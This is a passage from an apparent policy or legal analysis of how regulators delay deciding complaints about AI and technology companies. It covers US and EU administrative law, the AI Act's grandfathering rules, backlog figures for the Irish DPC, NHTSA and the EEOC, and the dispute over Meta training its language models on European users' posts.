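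This route is slow. Environmental groups petitioned the EPA in 1999, and eight years later they had won only an order to reconsider. They also had a stronger statute, because the Clean Air Act says the EPA "shall" set standards for pollutants it judges dangerous, while Congress said only that the FTC "may" make rules about deceptive practices. And if the FTC never answered the petition, the parents would have to argue unreasonable delay again.

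A duty that looks mandatory can also depend on a step that the agency is free not to take. *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, discusses a 2014 appeal over antibiotics in animal feed. In 1977 the FDA proposed withdrawing approval for some uses of penicillin and tetracyclines in feed, but it never held the hearings. The appeals court ruled that the FDA has to withdraw approval only if a hearing has found the drug unsafe, and that the agency could choose not to hold one. Farmers used the drugs throughout the 37 years between the proposal and the ruling.

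### Complaints under the GDPR

European complainants have much stronger formal rights. Article 77 of the GDPR lets people complain to a data protection authority, which must tell them about the progress and outcome. Article 78 lets them go to court to challenge a binding decision, or if the authority doesn't handle the complaint or doesn't report on its progress or outcome within three months. The right to go to court over inaction directly addresses non-decisions, and American complainants have no general equivalent. But an update is much easier to produce than a ruling. An authority that writes every few months to say that its inquiry continues has met the duty to inform, and the complainant must then persuade a judge that it isn't really handling the case.

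The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, strengthened these rights in December 2023 in two joined cases, C-26/22 and C-64/22. Two Germans had come out of insolvency with their remaining debts canceled. The public register deletes records of these discharges after six months, but SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, kept its copies for three years. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected the two people's complaints. It argued that a complaint was like a petition, so a court could check only that the authority had looked into it and replied. The Court of Justice held instead that national courts must be able to review the substance of such a decision in full.

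In September 2024, the same court set limits on that protection in case C-768/21. An employee of a German savings bank had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on. The customer wanted the authority to fine the bank. The court held that, as an exception, an authority that finds a breach need not use any of its corrective powers if the company has already ended the breach and made sure it won't recur. An AI company that is still doing what people complained about could hardly rely on that exception.

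Both judgments concern complaints that an authority had finished handling. A complainant can't use full court review until the authority decides, so every year the authority delays also postpones that review. Someone who doesn't want to wait can sue the company directly, as a consumer group in Germany did over Meta's AI training, but must then pay for the case and find the evidence.

In November 2025 the EU adopted a procedural regulation that sets deadlines for investigations in cross-border GDPR cases, which include most disputes with large technology companies. From 2 April 2027, the authority in charge of a case will normally have 15 months to complete its investigation, or 12 months if the case is simpler. In complex cases, it can extend the 15 months by up to 12 more. Many cases would be considerably shorter if authorities met these deadlines, but missing one will not decide the case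 in the complainant's favor or take the product off the market.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, requires the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to respond when a national authority asks it to look into a system it supervises. Within four months, the Office must either say that it intends to act or explain why it does not. If it opens an investigation and finds no grounds for a ruling against the company, it must close the case with a decision. Only an authority can trigger the four-month deadline; when an ordinary person complains, the Office "may" use its powers.

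### Complaints in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept most of the GDPR's wording after it left the EU, but British judges have read the right to complain more narrowly. In 2018, Jim Killock, a digital rights campaigner, and Michael Veale, an academic, complained to the Information Commissioner about online advertising auctions. In these auctions, websites send details about each visitor to many companies that might bid to show an advertisement. The Commissioner investigated, paused the work during the pandemic, and in September 2020 told them that their complaint was closed but that the wider inquiry into the industry would continue.

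In *Killock and Veale v. Information Commissioner* (2021), the Upper Tribunal held that a tribunal could order the Commissioner to deal with a neglected complaint, but could not reopen the outcome just because the complainants thought it wrong or inadequate. The Commissioner could therefore satisfy the law by closing the complaint while the disputed practice and the inquiry into it both continued, which is in effect a non-decision.

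*Delo v. Information Commissioner* (2023) concerned a customer who wanted all the data that the payments company Wise held about him. The Commissioner looked at the correspondence, concluded that Wise had probably complied, and took no further action. The Court of Appeal held that the Commissioner need not reach a definitive view on every complaint and has broad discretion over how far to investigate. Two months later, the Court of Justice of the European Union endorsed full judicial review of decisions on complaints, but its judgment doesn't bind British courts. Complainants are now much better protected in Germany than in Britain, although the right is worded almost identically in both countries.

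### Relying on an agency's tolerance

While a regulator leaves a case undecided, people make plans that depend on the product. Lawyers call the resulting stake a reliance interest, and American courts may require an agency to weigh it before changing its policy.

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy needn't prove that the new policy is better than the old one, but must explain the change more fully if people have come to rely seriously on the old one. The FCC had long been lenient about isolated swearwords on television. It became stricter in 2004 and then ruled against two awards shows that Fox had broadcast in 2002 and 2003. The Court upheld the stricter policy by five votes to four. When the case returned in 2012, however, the Court threw out the rulings against the broadcasters because the FCC hadn't given them fair notice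 of the stricter policy before the shows aired.

*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) made reliance much more powerful. Since 2012, a federal program had let people who came to the country illegally as children apply for work permits and temporary protection from deportation. It covered about 700,000 people when the Trump administration moved to end it in 2017. The Court blocked this, again by five to four, partly because officials had not considered that participants had started degrees, careers and families in reliance on the program. The government pointed out that the program's founding memo expressly conferred no rights. The majority replied that this might reduce the weight of people's reliance but didn't excuse officials from considering it.

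An AI company might cite both cases after a regulator has been silent for five years, but neither fits its situation well. In each, the agency had announced how it would treat people and then changed its position. A regulator that has never taken a position on a chatbot has not reversed one, and a company with a complaint pending against it knows that its practice is in dispute. EU law is stricter still, since a company that claims a legitimate expectation normally needs precise assurances from the authority, and silence does not provide them.

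The company's customers have a better argument. A hospital that built its scheduling around a language model may never have heard of the complaint, and a court could reasonably expect a regulator to consider how an order would affect the hospital's patients. But the regulator only has to weigh the hospital's interest and can still decide against it, perhaps by giving the hospital a year to switch. The claim is also much stronger if officials publicly promised to leave a practice alone, as the FDA did for years with many laboratory tests and e-cigarettes.

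In American law, announcing a nonenforcement program therefore makes it easier for opponents to challenge in court, but gives the people it covers something to rely on. According to *Accountability for Nonenforcement*, the presumption in *Chaney* protects even large cuts in enforcement unless the agency adopts a forward-looking program that exempts a whole category of people. When an agency stays silent, opponents have little to challenge, and the company has little protection if the agency later acts. So the third link between delay and acceptance, in which people read silence as permission, looks weak in court.

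### Time limits on penalties

Limitation periods, the deadlines for bringing a case, can let a company escape some of the consequences of its past conduct if a regulator delays. The FTC generally has to start proceedings within three years of a deceptive act to get refunds for customers. In the chatbot example, the FTC has been silent for four years, so it may no longer be able to get refunds for first-year subscribers, and the company may keep some of that revenue. The delay doesn't give the company a right to continue, however, and the FTC can still seek an order against what it is doing now.

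Under the amended AI Act, the AI Office has five years to act, but if a breach continues, the five years start only when the breach ends. A company that sold an unlawful system for eight years could still be fined up to five years after it stopped. This rule is one of the simplest protections against delay that a legislature can write, because a slow regulator loses evidence and public attention but keeps its legal power.

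### AI systems already on the market

Grandfathering can protect a disputed product far more than reliance does. It exempts products already in use from a new rule, either wholly or for a time, and the AI Act uses both kinds of exemption. The table shows how the Act's 2026 amendment, known as the AI omnibus and in force since 27 July 2026, treats older systems. The same dates appear in the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank.

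| Type of AI | Counts as old if on the market before | Must comply by |
|---|---|---|
| Generators of synthetic audio, images, video or text (duty to mark the output) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, if intended for public authorities | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030 |
| The same high-risk systems, if intended for private customers | 2 December 2027 | No date, unless the design changes significantly |

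Two hypothetical companies make software for ranking job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk. The first sells one copy to a French retailer on 1 December 2027, and the second makes its first sale on 3 December.

The second company must comply with all the high-risk rules before it sells anything. It has to assess and manage risks, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and show that the system conforms to the Act. The first company has to do none of this for private customers. Under Article 111, the date of the first sale of a given type and model determines whether the rules apply to all later copies, so the first company could sell 10,000 more in 2032 on the same terms. The retailer is also exempt from the Act's duties for users of high-risk systems. The two products might be identical and pose the same risk to applicants.

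The exemption ends if the company significantly changes the design after the cut-off date. That may happen quickly with software built on a language model, since companies often replace the underlying model within a year. Nobody yet knows how large a change regulators will accept before the exemption ends. The rule also gives the company a reason to put off improvements, including ones that would make the ranking fairer. If the software is intended for public authorities, both the company and the authorities using it must comply by August 2030. The Act's bans and the GDPR still apply to exempt systems.

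The omnibus enlarged the group of exempt systems. The high-risk rules for uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026, and systems sold before that date were exempt. The omnibus moved the start to 2 December 2027, which gave companies 16 more months to make a first sale. For AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, the rules now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

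EU legislators announced this postponement and gave reasons for it, so it isn't a non-decision. But they postponed because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready to enforce the Act on time. Keeping the old date would have been hard on honest firms, which couldn't easily comply with rules whose details didn't exist yet. Still, a system that reached the market during those 16 months gained a potentially permanent exemption because public bodies had fallen behind.

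Pending complaints could affect whether the exemption applies, which legislators may not have intended. According to the omnibus's preamble, the first copy must have been "lawfully" placed on the market. Suppose someone complains in 2026 that the first company trained its software on job applications without a legal basis. If a data protection authority upheld the complaint, a rival or a rejected applicant could argue that the first sale was never lawful and that the exemption fails. It is unclear whether this argument would succeed, because "lawfully" might refer only to product rules. Until the authority decides, the company can behave as if it were exempt.

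Grandfathering is the clearest case of the fourth link, in which law ratifies a practice. The date of first sale is enough to qualify a product, even if nobody reads the regulator's silence as permission. A product that attracted 500 complaints gets the same treatment as one that attracted none. The company benefits from having its product on the market when the new law arrives, and a regulator that leaves a complaint undecided until then makes that more likely.

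### The case for letting agencies wait

Sunstein and Vermeule (2014), in *The Law of “Not Now”*, defend much of this freedom. Both are Harvard law professors, and Sunstein had recently run the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Agencies have more to do than they have the resources to do, so they must judge which policies matter most and put others off. Sunstein and Vermeule would generally let an agency wait unless Congress has set a deadline, the delay evades what a statute requires, or the agency's reasons are arbitrary.

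The Regulatory Review's *How Should We Judge Agencies' Decisions "Not to Decide?"* points out a difficulty in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The ruling seems to limit an agency that is considering whether to make a decision to the factors that would govern the decision itself. Taken literally, this means the FTC could not cite a heavy workload as a reason to postpone a rule on chatbots, since workload has no bearing on whether chatbots deceive people. That can't be how agencies are supposed to work, and it conflicts with the concern for resources in *Chaney*.

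Another argument for patience applies when a technology is new. If a court made the FTC rule on the therapist chatbot complaint within three months, the FTC might well reject it for lack of evidence, which would help the company more than leaving the complaint pending.

Deacon (2010), in *Deregulation Through Nonenforcement*, argues against leaving nonenforcement largely free of judicial review, drawing on examples from the George W. Bush administration. To repeal a rule, a government has to publish a proposal, take comments and defend the result in court. It can lose, as the Reagan administration did in 1983 over its repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. If the government instead stops enforcing the rule, which is a deliberate form of policy drift, it gets much of the same benefit and a court will probably never review the decision. Deacon argues that this gives governments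 an incentive to choose the less visible method, and that voters then can't hold them responsible for a policy they never see.

Justice Thurgood Marshall proposed a middle course in 1985. He agreed that the prisoners in *Chaney* should lose but rejected the presumption against review. He would have let courts examine refusals to enforce while giving agencies a great deal of latitude. The FDA would still have won, because it had explained that other problems were more pressing and the dispute affected only about 200 people, but an agency that gave no explanation might have lost. Marshall's approach would take some staff time, but agencies would no longer gain an advantage by not explaining their refusals.

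For most complaints, Sunstein and Vermeule have the better argument. Justice William Brennan, who supported the presumption, reasoned that every day agencies make hundreds of isolated decisions not to enforce, and that Congress can't have wanted judges to review such "mundane matters". His reasoning fits a complaint about one mislabeled vitamin, but not one about how a chatbot with several hundred million users handles their data, especially if every competitor does the same. Leaving the chatbot complaint undecided can affect as many people as a general policy, so Deacon's concern about accountability fully applies.

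None of this shows how often regulators use their freedom to wait, or why. Published rulings come from the few complainants with the money and persistence to sue, and Deacon's examples illustrate an incentive but don't measure how many agencies respond to it. Legal duties also don't reliably predict how quickly regulators act. No court could have forced the FTC to investigate Google Buzz, yet the agency reached a binding settlement 20 months after EPIC's complaint. The Irish regulator has had a legal duty to handle complaints since 2018, but it spent up to eight years on the complaints that led to its Google fine.

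## What backlog and staffing figures show

The law gives regulators a lot of freedom to wait, and case counts are the obvious way to measure how often they do. The counts can show that delay is common and help explain it, but they can't show that delay led to any practice being accepted. Few regulators separate complaints about AI from complaints about doorbell cameras or unanswered emails. The counts also group very different outcomes as "closed".

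### Complaints to European authorities

The Irish regulator matters most here because it supervises many large technology companies. The Data Protection Commission (2026) received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, and concluded 11,734. These cases include simple queries. The law firm Matheson's summary, *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026), reports that 3,385 cases went on to formal complaint handling, while the Data Protection Commission concluded 2,569 through that process. The regulator formally rejected or dismissed only 53 complaints during the year.

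The Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2026) reported figures on the age of open complaints, which the regulator released under freedom of information law. Of the 2,857 complaints lodged in 2022, 155 (about 5%) were still open, as were 248 (about 8%) of the 2,940 from 2023. Another 213 open complaints dated from 2018 to 2021. (RTÉ's total for 2025 is 3,681 complaints, not 3,385, so the two sources probably define a complaint differently.) The regulator therefore closes the great majority of complaints within a few years. The remaining ones are unlikely to be a random sample, since settling a dispute over a missing medical file is much easier than ruling on how a company trained a language model.

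Large inquiries move far more slowly. According to William Fry's *A Record-Breaking Year*, the Irish regulator had 87 statutory inquiries open at the end of 2025, only two fewer than a year earlier. It issued 11 inquiry decisions in 2024 and finished four large inquiries in 2025. Even if it opened no new inquiries, clearing all 87 would take about eight years at the 2024 pace and nearly 22 at the 2025 pace. But inquiries vary widely in size, and one of the four finished in 2025 ended with a €530 million fine for TikTok over sending Europeans' data to China.

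The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, counted 1,299 procedures across Europe in 2025 under the system that puts one authority in charge of a cross-border case. Of these, 572 led to final decisions. The other 727 weren't necessarily stuck, because some must have begun late in the year. Luxembourg's Data Protection Commission received 846 complaints in 2025 but handled 1,909, so more than half of its caseload seems to have come from earlier years.

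Complaints rose in many places in 2025. In the Netherlands, complaints and tips rose by more than 75%, to over 13,500, according to Linklaters. Complaints in the German state of Hesse rose by 58%, according to heise online's *State data protection officers report record complaints and data breaches*. The increase in France was smaller, at 10%, according to Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches*.

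Much of this growth is due to AI, largely because people use it to write their complaints. The Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026) describes some people in Ireland pasting both their chatbot prompt and its answer into the complaint form. Hesse's regulator also blames new problems that AI systems cause, such as false statements about people. The surge is therefore poor evidence that opposition to AI is growing, but it slows the handling of all complaints, including those about AI.

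In the best-known measure of official inaction, the privacy group noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculates that only 1.3% of cases before EU authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The cases include both complaints and investigations that authorities began themselves. The share ending in a fine ranged from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia.

The share of cases that end in a fine doesn't show how often regulators fail to decide, because a case without a fine may have ended in an order, a reprimand, a settlement or a justified dismissal, and one fine can answer thousands of complaints. Ireland fined companies in only 0.26% of cases, but its fines averaged €476 million a year, more than any other country's. noyb's comparison of Spain's 378 data protection fines in 2022 with the country's 3.7 million speeding tickets is weak, because a camera can measure a car's speed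 but no device can determine whether a company had a lawful reason to use someone's data.

noyb's survey of data protection professionals is more useful. Of those who answered, 61.5% said that a fine against another organization would influence their own company's compliance. These are opinions about what companies would do, and noyb campaigns for more fines. If they are right, though, an undecided case against one AI company also leaves its rivals with less reason to be careful.

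### How a queue grows

The Irish regulator's backlog grew by 581 cases in 2024 and by 4,426 in 2025, because it took in more cases than it concluded. If staff deal with cases strictly in order, a new case's wait in years equals the number of cases ahead of it divided by the number staff close each year. At 11,734 closures a year, the 2025 increase alone adds about four and a half months to that wait.

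The table extends this calculation, leaving out cases already open at the start of 2025. It assumes 20,000 new cases a year from 2026, because the regulator was on course to pass that number in the middle of the year. It also assumes closures keep rising by 12% a year, as they did in 2025.

| Year | New cases | Closed | Queue at year's end | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | 16,160 | 11,734 | 4,426 | 4.5 months |
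| 2026 | 20,000 | 13,142 | 11,284 | 10.3 months |
| 2027 | 20,000 | 14,719 | 16,565 | 13.5 months |
| 2028 | 20,000 | 16,485 | 20,080 | 14.6 months |
| 2029 | 20,000 | 18,464 | 21,616 | 14.0 months |
| 2030 | 20,000 | 20,679 | 20,937 | 12.1 months |

The queue keeps growing for three years after new cases level off and starts to shrink only in 2030. A short surge in complaints can therefore slow a regulator down for a long time, even one that becomes more productive every year.

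Still, a wait of 14 months doesn't explain a case that lasts eight years. Offices rarely handle cases strictly in order. Staff can answer a simple query in an afternoon, and managers who report how many cases they close each year have a reason to put simple queries first. If easy cases always go first, the hardest ones can wait indefinitely while the average wait still seems reasonable. A complaint about an AI model's training data is probably among those that wait longest.

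### Vehicle-safety investigations

The most careful measurements of delay come from an audit of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates dangerous defects in cars, including in Tesla's driver-assistance software. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, compared a sample of investigations with the agency's own time limits. Of 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019, 26 missed the limit, as did seven of eight from 2021.

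| Type of investigation | Time limit in days | Average days open, 2018–19 sample | Average days open, 2021 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation (a first look at a possible defect) | 120 | 617 | 296 |
| Engineering analysis (a deeper technical study) | 365 | 1,001 | 307 |
| Defect petition (a request from the public) | 120 | 339 | 175 |
| Recall query (whether a recall was adequate) | 120 | 488 | none in sample |
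| Audit query (whether a manufacturer met its duties) | 120 | 1,053 | none in sample |

The 2021 investigations look much faster, but they had been running for less time when the auditors did their analysis. Half of them were still open then, as were 11 of the 27 earlier ones, so the true average durations for both samples are longer than those reported. The samples are also small, and the 2021 figures for engineering analyses and petitions come from one case each.

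Staff told the auditors that the delays came from limited resources, an unprecedented volume of correspondence, the time managers took to approve documents, and manufacturers' requests for extensions. Officials also spent extra time wording their rejections of petitions tactfully. Federal rules require the agency to answer a petition within 120 days, but it took 695 days to deny one it received in April 2018.

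The ratio of investigations to complaints can understate how much a regulator does. According to the same audit, NHTSA received 75,267 consumer complaints in 2019 and opened 88 investigations, or one for every 855 complaints. But manufacturers often recalled vehicles after talking to the agency and before it opened an investigation, and NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls that year, covering 38.6 million vehicles. Many complaints that never led to an investigation may still have helped get cars repaired.

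### The EEOC's closed charges

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination, reduced its backlog in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2025. According to its *FY 2027 Agency Performance Plan and FY 2025 Agency Performance Report* (2026), it received 88,201 charges (complaints against employers), resolved 90,743, and had 49,807 still open at the end of the year, 4% fewer than a year earlier.

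Some of those resolutions closed charges without deciding them. On 15 September 2025, an internal memo told staff to close every charge based only on disparate impact by the end of the month. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral policy harms one group, such as women, far more than others without good justification, whether or not anyone intended it. The National Law Review's *Final Impact?* (2025) reports that staff were to record the reason for closure as "other". The only exception was for charges in which staff could reach a finding of no reasonable cause by 31 October, so they could still reject such a charge on its merits but could no longer uphold one.

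The memo matters for AI because employers use software to screen job applicants. Applicants rejected by a program can seldom show that anyone meant to discriminate, so disparate impact is often their most promising argument. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth, adds that the agency eliminated the jobs of many in-house statisticians and labor economists, whose work is critical in cases about unintentional discrimination by hiring software.

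These closures are non-decisions because the EEOC neither upheld nor rejected the charges, and the employers could carry on. The closures don't appear in a table of pending cases, which makes the agency look more efficient. It isn't clear how many charges the EEOC closed this way, or how many of them involved software.

The agency did send the complainants letters that let them sue their employers within 90 days (Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025)). But an applicant who sues has to pay for an analysis of the software, which a federal investigator could have done for free. Forcing the EEOC to keep investigating is even harder. Leah Cross, an Amazon driver, filed a charge in May 2023 alleging that delivery quotas left drivers no time to use a bathroom and were especially hard on women. The EEOC dismissed the charge on 29 September 2025. She sued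 the agency, and a federal judge ruled in November that she had no standing because she had not shown a recognized injury (Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Wins Dismissal of Amazon Worker’s Disparate Impact Lawsuit* (2025)).

Even simple counts can be unreliable. The EEOC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) reports that the state and local agencies that share the EEOC's work received 37,208 charges in fiscal 2025 and resolved 40,923. Their backlog should therefore have fallen by 3,715, but the reported backlog rose by 2,105, to 63,974. Transfers between agencies might explain this discrepancy of almost 6,000 charges, but the figures are too inconsistent to support precise conclusions.

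### Measuring the pacing problem

Legal scholars call the growing gap between technological change and slower legal adaptation the pacing problem. A backlog measures only part of this gap, because a regulator can also fall behind by never noticing a new product. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes ways to measure the gap for robots and other AI-controlled machines. Reporting latency is the time it takes for a system's use and effects to become visible to the authorities. Institutional response time is the time between the verification of a problem and an institution's substantive response. Liu would also record coverage, the share of deployments that companies report, since a regulator might respond quickly to the few it can see.

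Liu counts opening a formal review as a substantive response, but not a public statement or a preliminary consultation. By that measure, the Irish regulator responded to concerns about Google's PaLM 2 model when it opened its inquiry, even if it never issues a ruling. Studying non-decisions therefore requires measuring both the time to a response and the time from a case's opening to its outcome. The audit of NHTSA has examples of both. The agency took 331 days to tell one petitioner that it would investigate, and its preliminary evaluations took an average of 617 days.

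Response times would be more informative alongside regular data on use. Liu wants large companies that deploy robots to report where they use them and for how many hours. In one illustration, a review would start automatically if the robots' hours rose by more than 20% in a year while the hours of workers doing the same tasks fell by more than 10%. Liu stresses that these thresholds are untested. If hospitals and employers reported their use of AI software in a similar way, researchers could match the reports to complaint dates and check whether use grew faster while a regulator was undecided.

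### Lack of capacity and other explanations

Regulators usually attribute delay to a lack of capacity, meaning the staff, money, expertise, information and legal powers they need to decide cases. The Irish figures partly support this explanation, because new cases rose by 45% in a year and closures by only 12%. The regulator had 295 staff at the end of 2025, according to Maples Group. It had asked the government for another €10 million a year, which would have brought its spending to €39.8 million (The Irish Times, *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers*, 2025).

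However, adding capacity has often not produced more decisions, which suggests that capacity isn't the main constraint. NHTSA's defect office grew from 54 staff in 2016 to 88 in 2021. It opened an average of 18 preliminary evaluations and five engineering analyses a year before it grew, and 17 and four afterwards. noyb reports that the Dutch data protection authority's budget rose by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties makes a similar case about the whole EU, where data protection authorities' combined budgets doubled between 2016 and 2022, to more than €320 million (Agence Europe).

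The EU-wide comparison is weak because the GDPR, which took effect in 2018, gave the authorities far more to do. The NHTSA figures are stronger evidence, although the new staff may have spent their time on recalls and correspondence.

Extra caseworkers may also lack the skills that AI cases need. A regulator can't easily rule on a hiring algorithm if nobody on its staff can test one. The FTC tried to fix this by setting up an Office of Technology with software engineers, data scientists and other specialists, according to a review of its AI work up to January 2025 (FTC, 2025). The review doesn't include the number of specialists, so it is hard to judge how many AI cases they could take on at once. The EEOC, by contrast, cut its statisticians.

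The EEOC selected charges for closure by legal theory, after President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate impact a low priority. Lack of capacity can't explain the closures, which were an unusually open political choice.

Political choices can also be hard to distinguish from a lack of capacity, because politicians set the budgets. NHTSA had 805 employees in fiscal 2024, up from 675 a year earlier (Fortune, 2025), but by July 2025 it was losing more than a quarter of its staff (Claims Journal, *US Auto Safety Agency Shedding More Than 25% Of Employees*, 2025). The EEOC went from 2,027 full-time-equivalent staff in fiscal 2025 to 1,803 in 2026. A government that wants fewer decisions can cut staff without stating that aim, and the resulting backlog will look like the result of an ordinary staff shortage.

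The EEOC nevertheless expects to resolve about 100,000 charges in fiscal 2027, 10% more than in 2025, with 9% fewer staff. Either better technology or a briefer look at each charge might make that possible, and either would shrink the backlog.

Fear of losing in court is harder to detect. It would make regulators slow and thorough in big cases against rich companies, but so would the complexity of those cases. NHTSA's leaders told the auditors that thoroughness affects how long an investigation takes, but didn't say how much of it was meant to prepare for a possible court case. The EEOC filed 94 lawsuits in fiscal 2025, about one for every 940 charges it received. That could reflect caution, a shortage of lawyers or weak charges. From January 2025, the agency also had too few commissioners to approve its more ambitious lawsuits.

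In Ireland, fear of company appeals is at most a partial explanation. According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, the European Data Protection Board had overruled 75% of the Irish regulator's decisions in European cases and demanded tougher enforcement. The regulator therefore had as much reason to worry about being too lenient as too harsh.

Regulators may be concentrating on the cases that matter most, which would be consistent with NHTSA's many recalls and Ireland's TikTok fine. That would help explain why a regulator opens few investigations, but it is a weaker explanation for why one with a 120-day limit takes 617 days. The auditors also found that 41% of NHTSA's records of possible defects, including some about fires and fuel leaks, lacked the priority scores that its own procedures required. Without those scores, NHTSA can't be sure it is working on the right cases.

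Lack of capacity is a good explanation for slow answers to the many small complaints, but a much weaker one for large cases that stay open for years. The EU's new deadlines for cross-border investigations will provide a better test from April 2027. If authorities start finishing inquiries in 15 months with roughly the staff they have now, many of the earlier delays were probably avoidable.

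## A European case step by step: Meta's use of personal data to train AI

Court papers and official statements date almost every step of the dispute over Meta's AI training, so the case shows what one company did while a regulator was undecided. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, wanted to train its Llama language models on European adults' public posts without asking for their consent. It told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) about the plan in March 2024 and started training on 27 May 2025. By then the DPC had neither prohibited the training nor found it lawful. In October 2026, EU governments backed a change to the GDPR that would write Meta's main legal argument into the law.

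### Legitimate interest

The GDPR recognizes six legal grounds for using personal data, of which consent is the best known. Meta relied on another, legitimate interest, which lets a company use people's data without their consent if it passes a three-step test developed by the EU's Court of Justice. First, the company must be pursuing a legitimate interest, which can be purely commercial. Second, it must need the data for that purpose, meaning that no less intrusive method would work equally well. Third, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

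The choice of legal basis matters most for people who do nothing. Suppose that only 10 of every 100 users react to a notice about AI training. If the company needs consent, it gets data from at most 10 users, whereas under legitimate interest it gets data from at least 90, because it can use the data of anyone who ignores the notice. Users can object, but they have to know about the training and find the form.

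Stricter rules cover sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. The company can use such data only if an exception applies, for instance if the person it describes has clearly made it public. Years of Facebook posts contain plenty of sensitive data, and much of it is about someone other than the person posting.

### An eleven-month pause

On 6 June 2024, noyb announced complaints in 11 EU countries. It asked their authorities to use an emergency procedure that allows temporary measures even when another country's regulator leads the case. Four days later, Meta said training would begin on 26 June.

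The training didn't begin as planned. The DPC, the Irish regulator, had objections of its own, and Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer group in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, sent Meta a warning letter. Meta told users that it was postponing the plan because of feedback from regulators. According to *AI hot mess*, a detailed and very critical account by Pesch, a German professor of data protection law, Meta publicly expressed disappointment that the DPC had asked it to wait.

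Meta's training on personal data was paused for the next eleven months, so delay hurt the company. The complaints were still open, but because of the pause, this period doesn't meet the definition of a non-decision. The DPC obtained the pause by request, without a formal order, although Meta must have known that one was possible.

The DPC used the time to seek a common European position by requesting an opinion from the European Data Protection Board on 4 September 2024. The Board normally has eight weeks, but its chair extended the deadline because the subject was complex. The members adopted the opinion on 17 December.

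The Board accepted that legitimate interest can be a valid ground for training AI models on personal data. It said authorities should check whether anonymous or synthetic data would be enough, and whether the model might memorize personal details and reproduce them. To judge what users could reasonably expect, authorities should consider whether the data was public, how people were connected to the company, and what privacy settings they had.

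The opinion settled a general question of law but not the complaints about Meta. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), the Board provided "general criteria" for authorities to take into account. Authorities, mainly the DPC, still had to apply them to Facebook and Instagram.

### Six days in May 2025

Meta returned to the DPC with a revised plan and on 14 April 2025 announced a new start date of 27 May. The consumer group sent another warning letter on 30 April and asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction on 12 May.

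The DPC published its statement on 21 May, the day before the hearing. It lists what Meta had changed in response to its recommendations:

- clearer notices to users, and more time to respond to them
- an objection form that was easier to use and worked inside the apps
- removal of identifying details from the training data, and filters on the data and on the model's output
- updated assessments of the risks and of Meta's legal ground

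The DPC also required Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked, and expected the report in October 2025. It said it would continue monitoring. It made no finding in the statement on whether the training was lawful.

The hearing lasted six hours. The official minutes are three pages long and leave out most of the discussion, so the fullest account comes from Pesch, who spoke to two people in the room, one on the consumer group's side and one independent observer. They gave her similar accounts. The judges suggested that Meta wait another two or three months or start with only one of its platforms. Meta refused and said training on one platform alone was impossible.

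The data protection commissioner of Hamburg, where Meta has an office, expressed serious concerns at the hearing. He had already started an emergency procedure and given Meta until 26 May to respond. According to press reports cited by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), he intended to stop the training on German users' data for at least three months. *Meta AI* (2025), by noyb, describes the procedure as also directed against the DPC, since it would have required the Irish regulator itself to stop Meta.

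On 23 May the court refused the injunction. On 27 May it published its reasons, and the Hamburg commissioner dropped his procedure, citing the judgment and the need for a consistent European position. Meta began training the same day.

### What the Cologne judges relied on

The judges worked through the three-step test themselves, and on most points they cited sources other than the DPC. The text of the judgment therefore only partly supports the suspicion that they deferred to the DPC, which hadn't decided anything.

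| Step | What the judges concluded | What they mainly relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Is the interest legitimate? | Yes. Meta wanted to offer an AI assistant adapted to regional habits | The Court of Justice, the Board's opinion, and the Hamburg commissioner's agreement on this point |
| Is the data necessary? | Yes. They saw no sufficiently reliable alternative | Meta's evidence. Hamburg agreed in principle but had doubts about details such as credit card numbers |
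| Do users' interests outweigh Meta's? | No | The posts were already public, and users could object or make them private |

In their account of the facts, the judges note that the Irish regulator, the DPC, did not prohibit the training and asked for a report. Pesch reports that in paragraph 104 they wrote that the DPC had not prohibited the training so far ("bislang") because it wanted to watch the consequences first. The judges therefore knew that the DPC was waiting and hadn't cleared Meta.

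The DPC's statement may have influenced the court more than the text of the ruling suggests. Pesch's two sources say the court announced at the hearing that it would probably have to agree with the DPC's assessment. She finds this disturbing because the DPC's statement was one page long, cited no provision of the GDPR and had appeared only the night before. She also objects that the judges relied on informal written statements from a Meta manager but called them formal affirmations, which carry criminal penalties if false.

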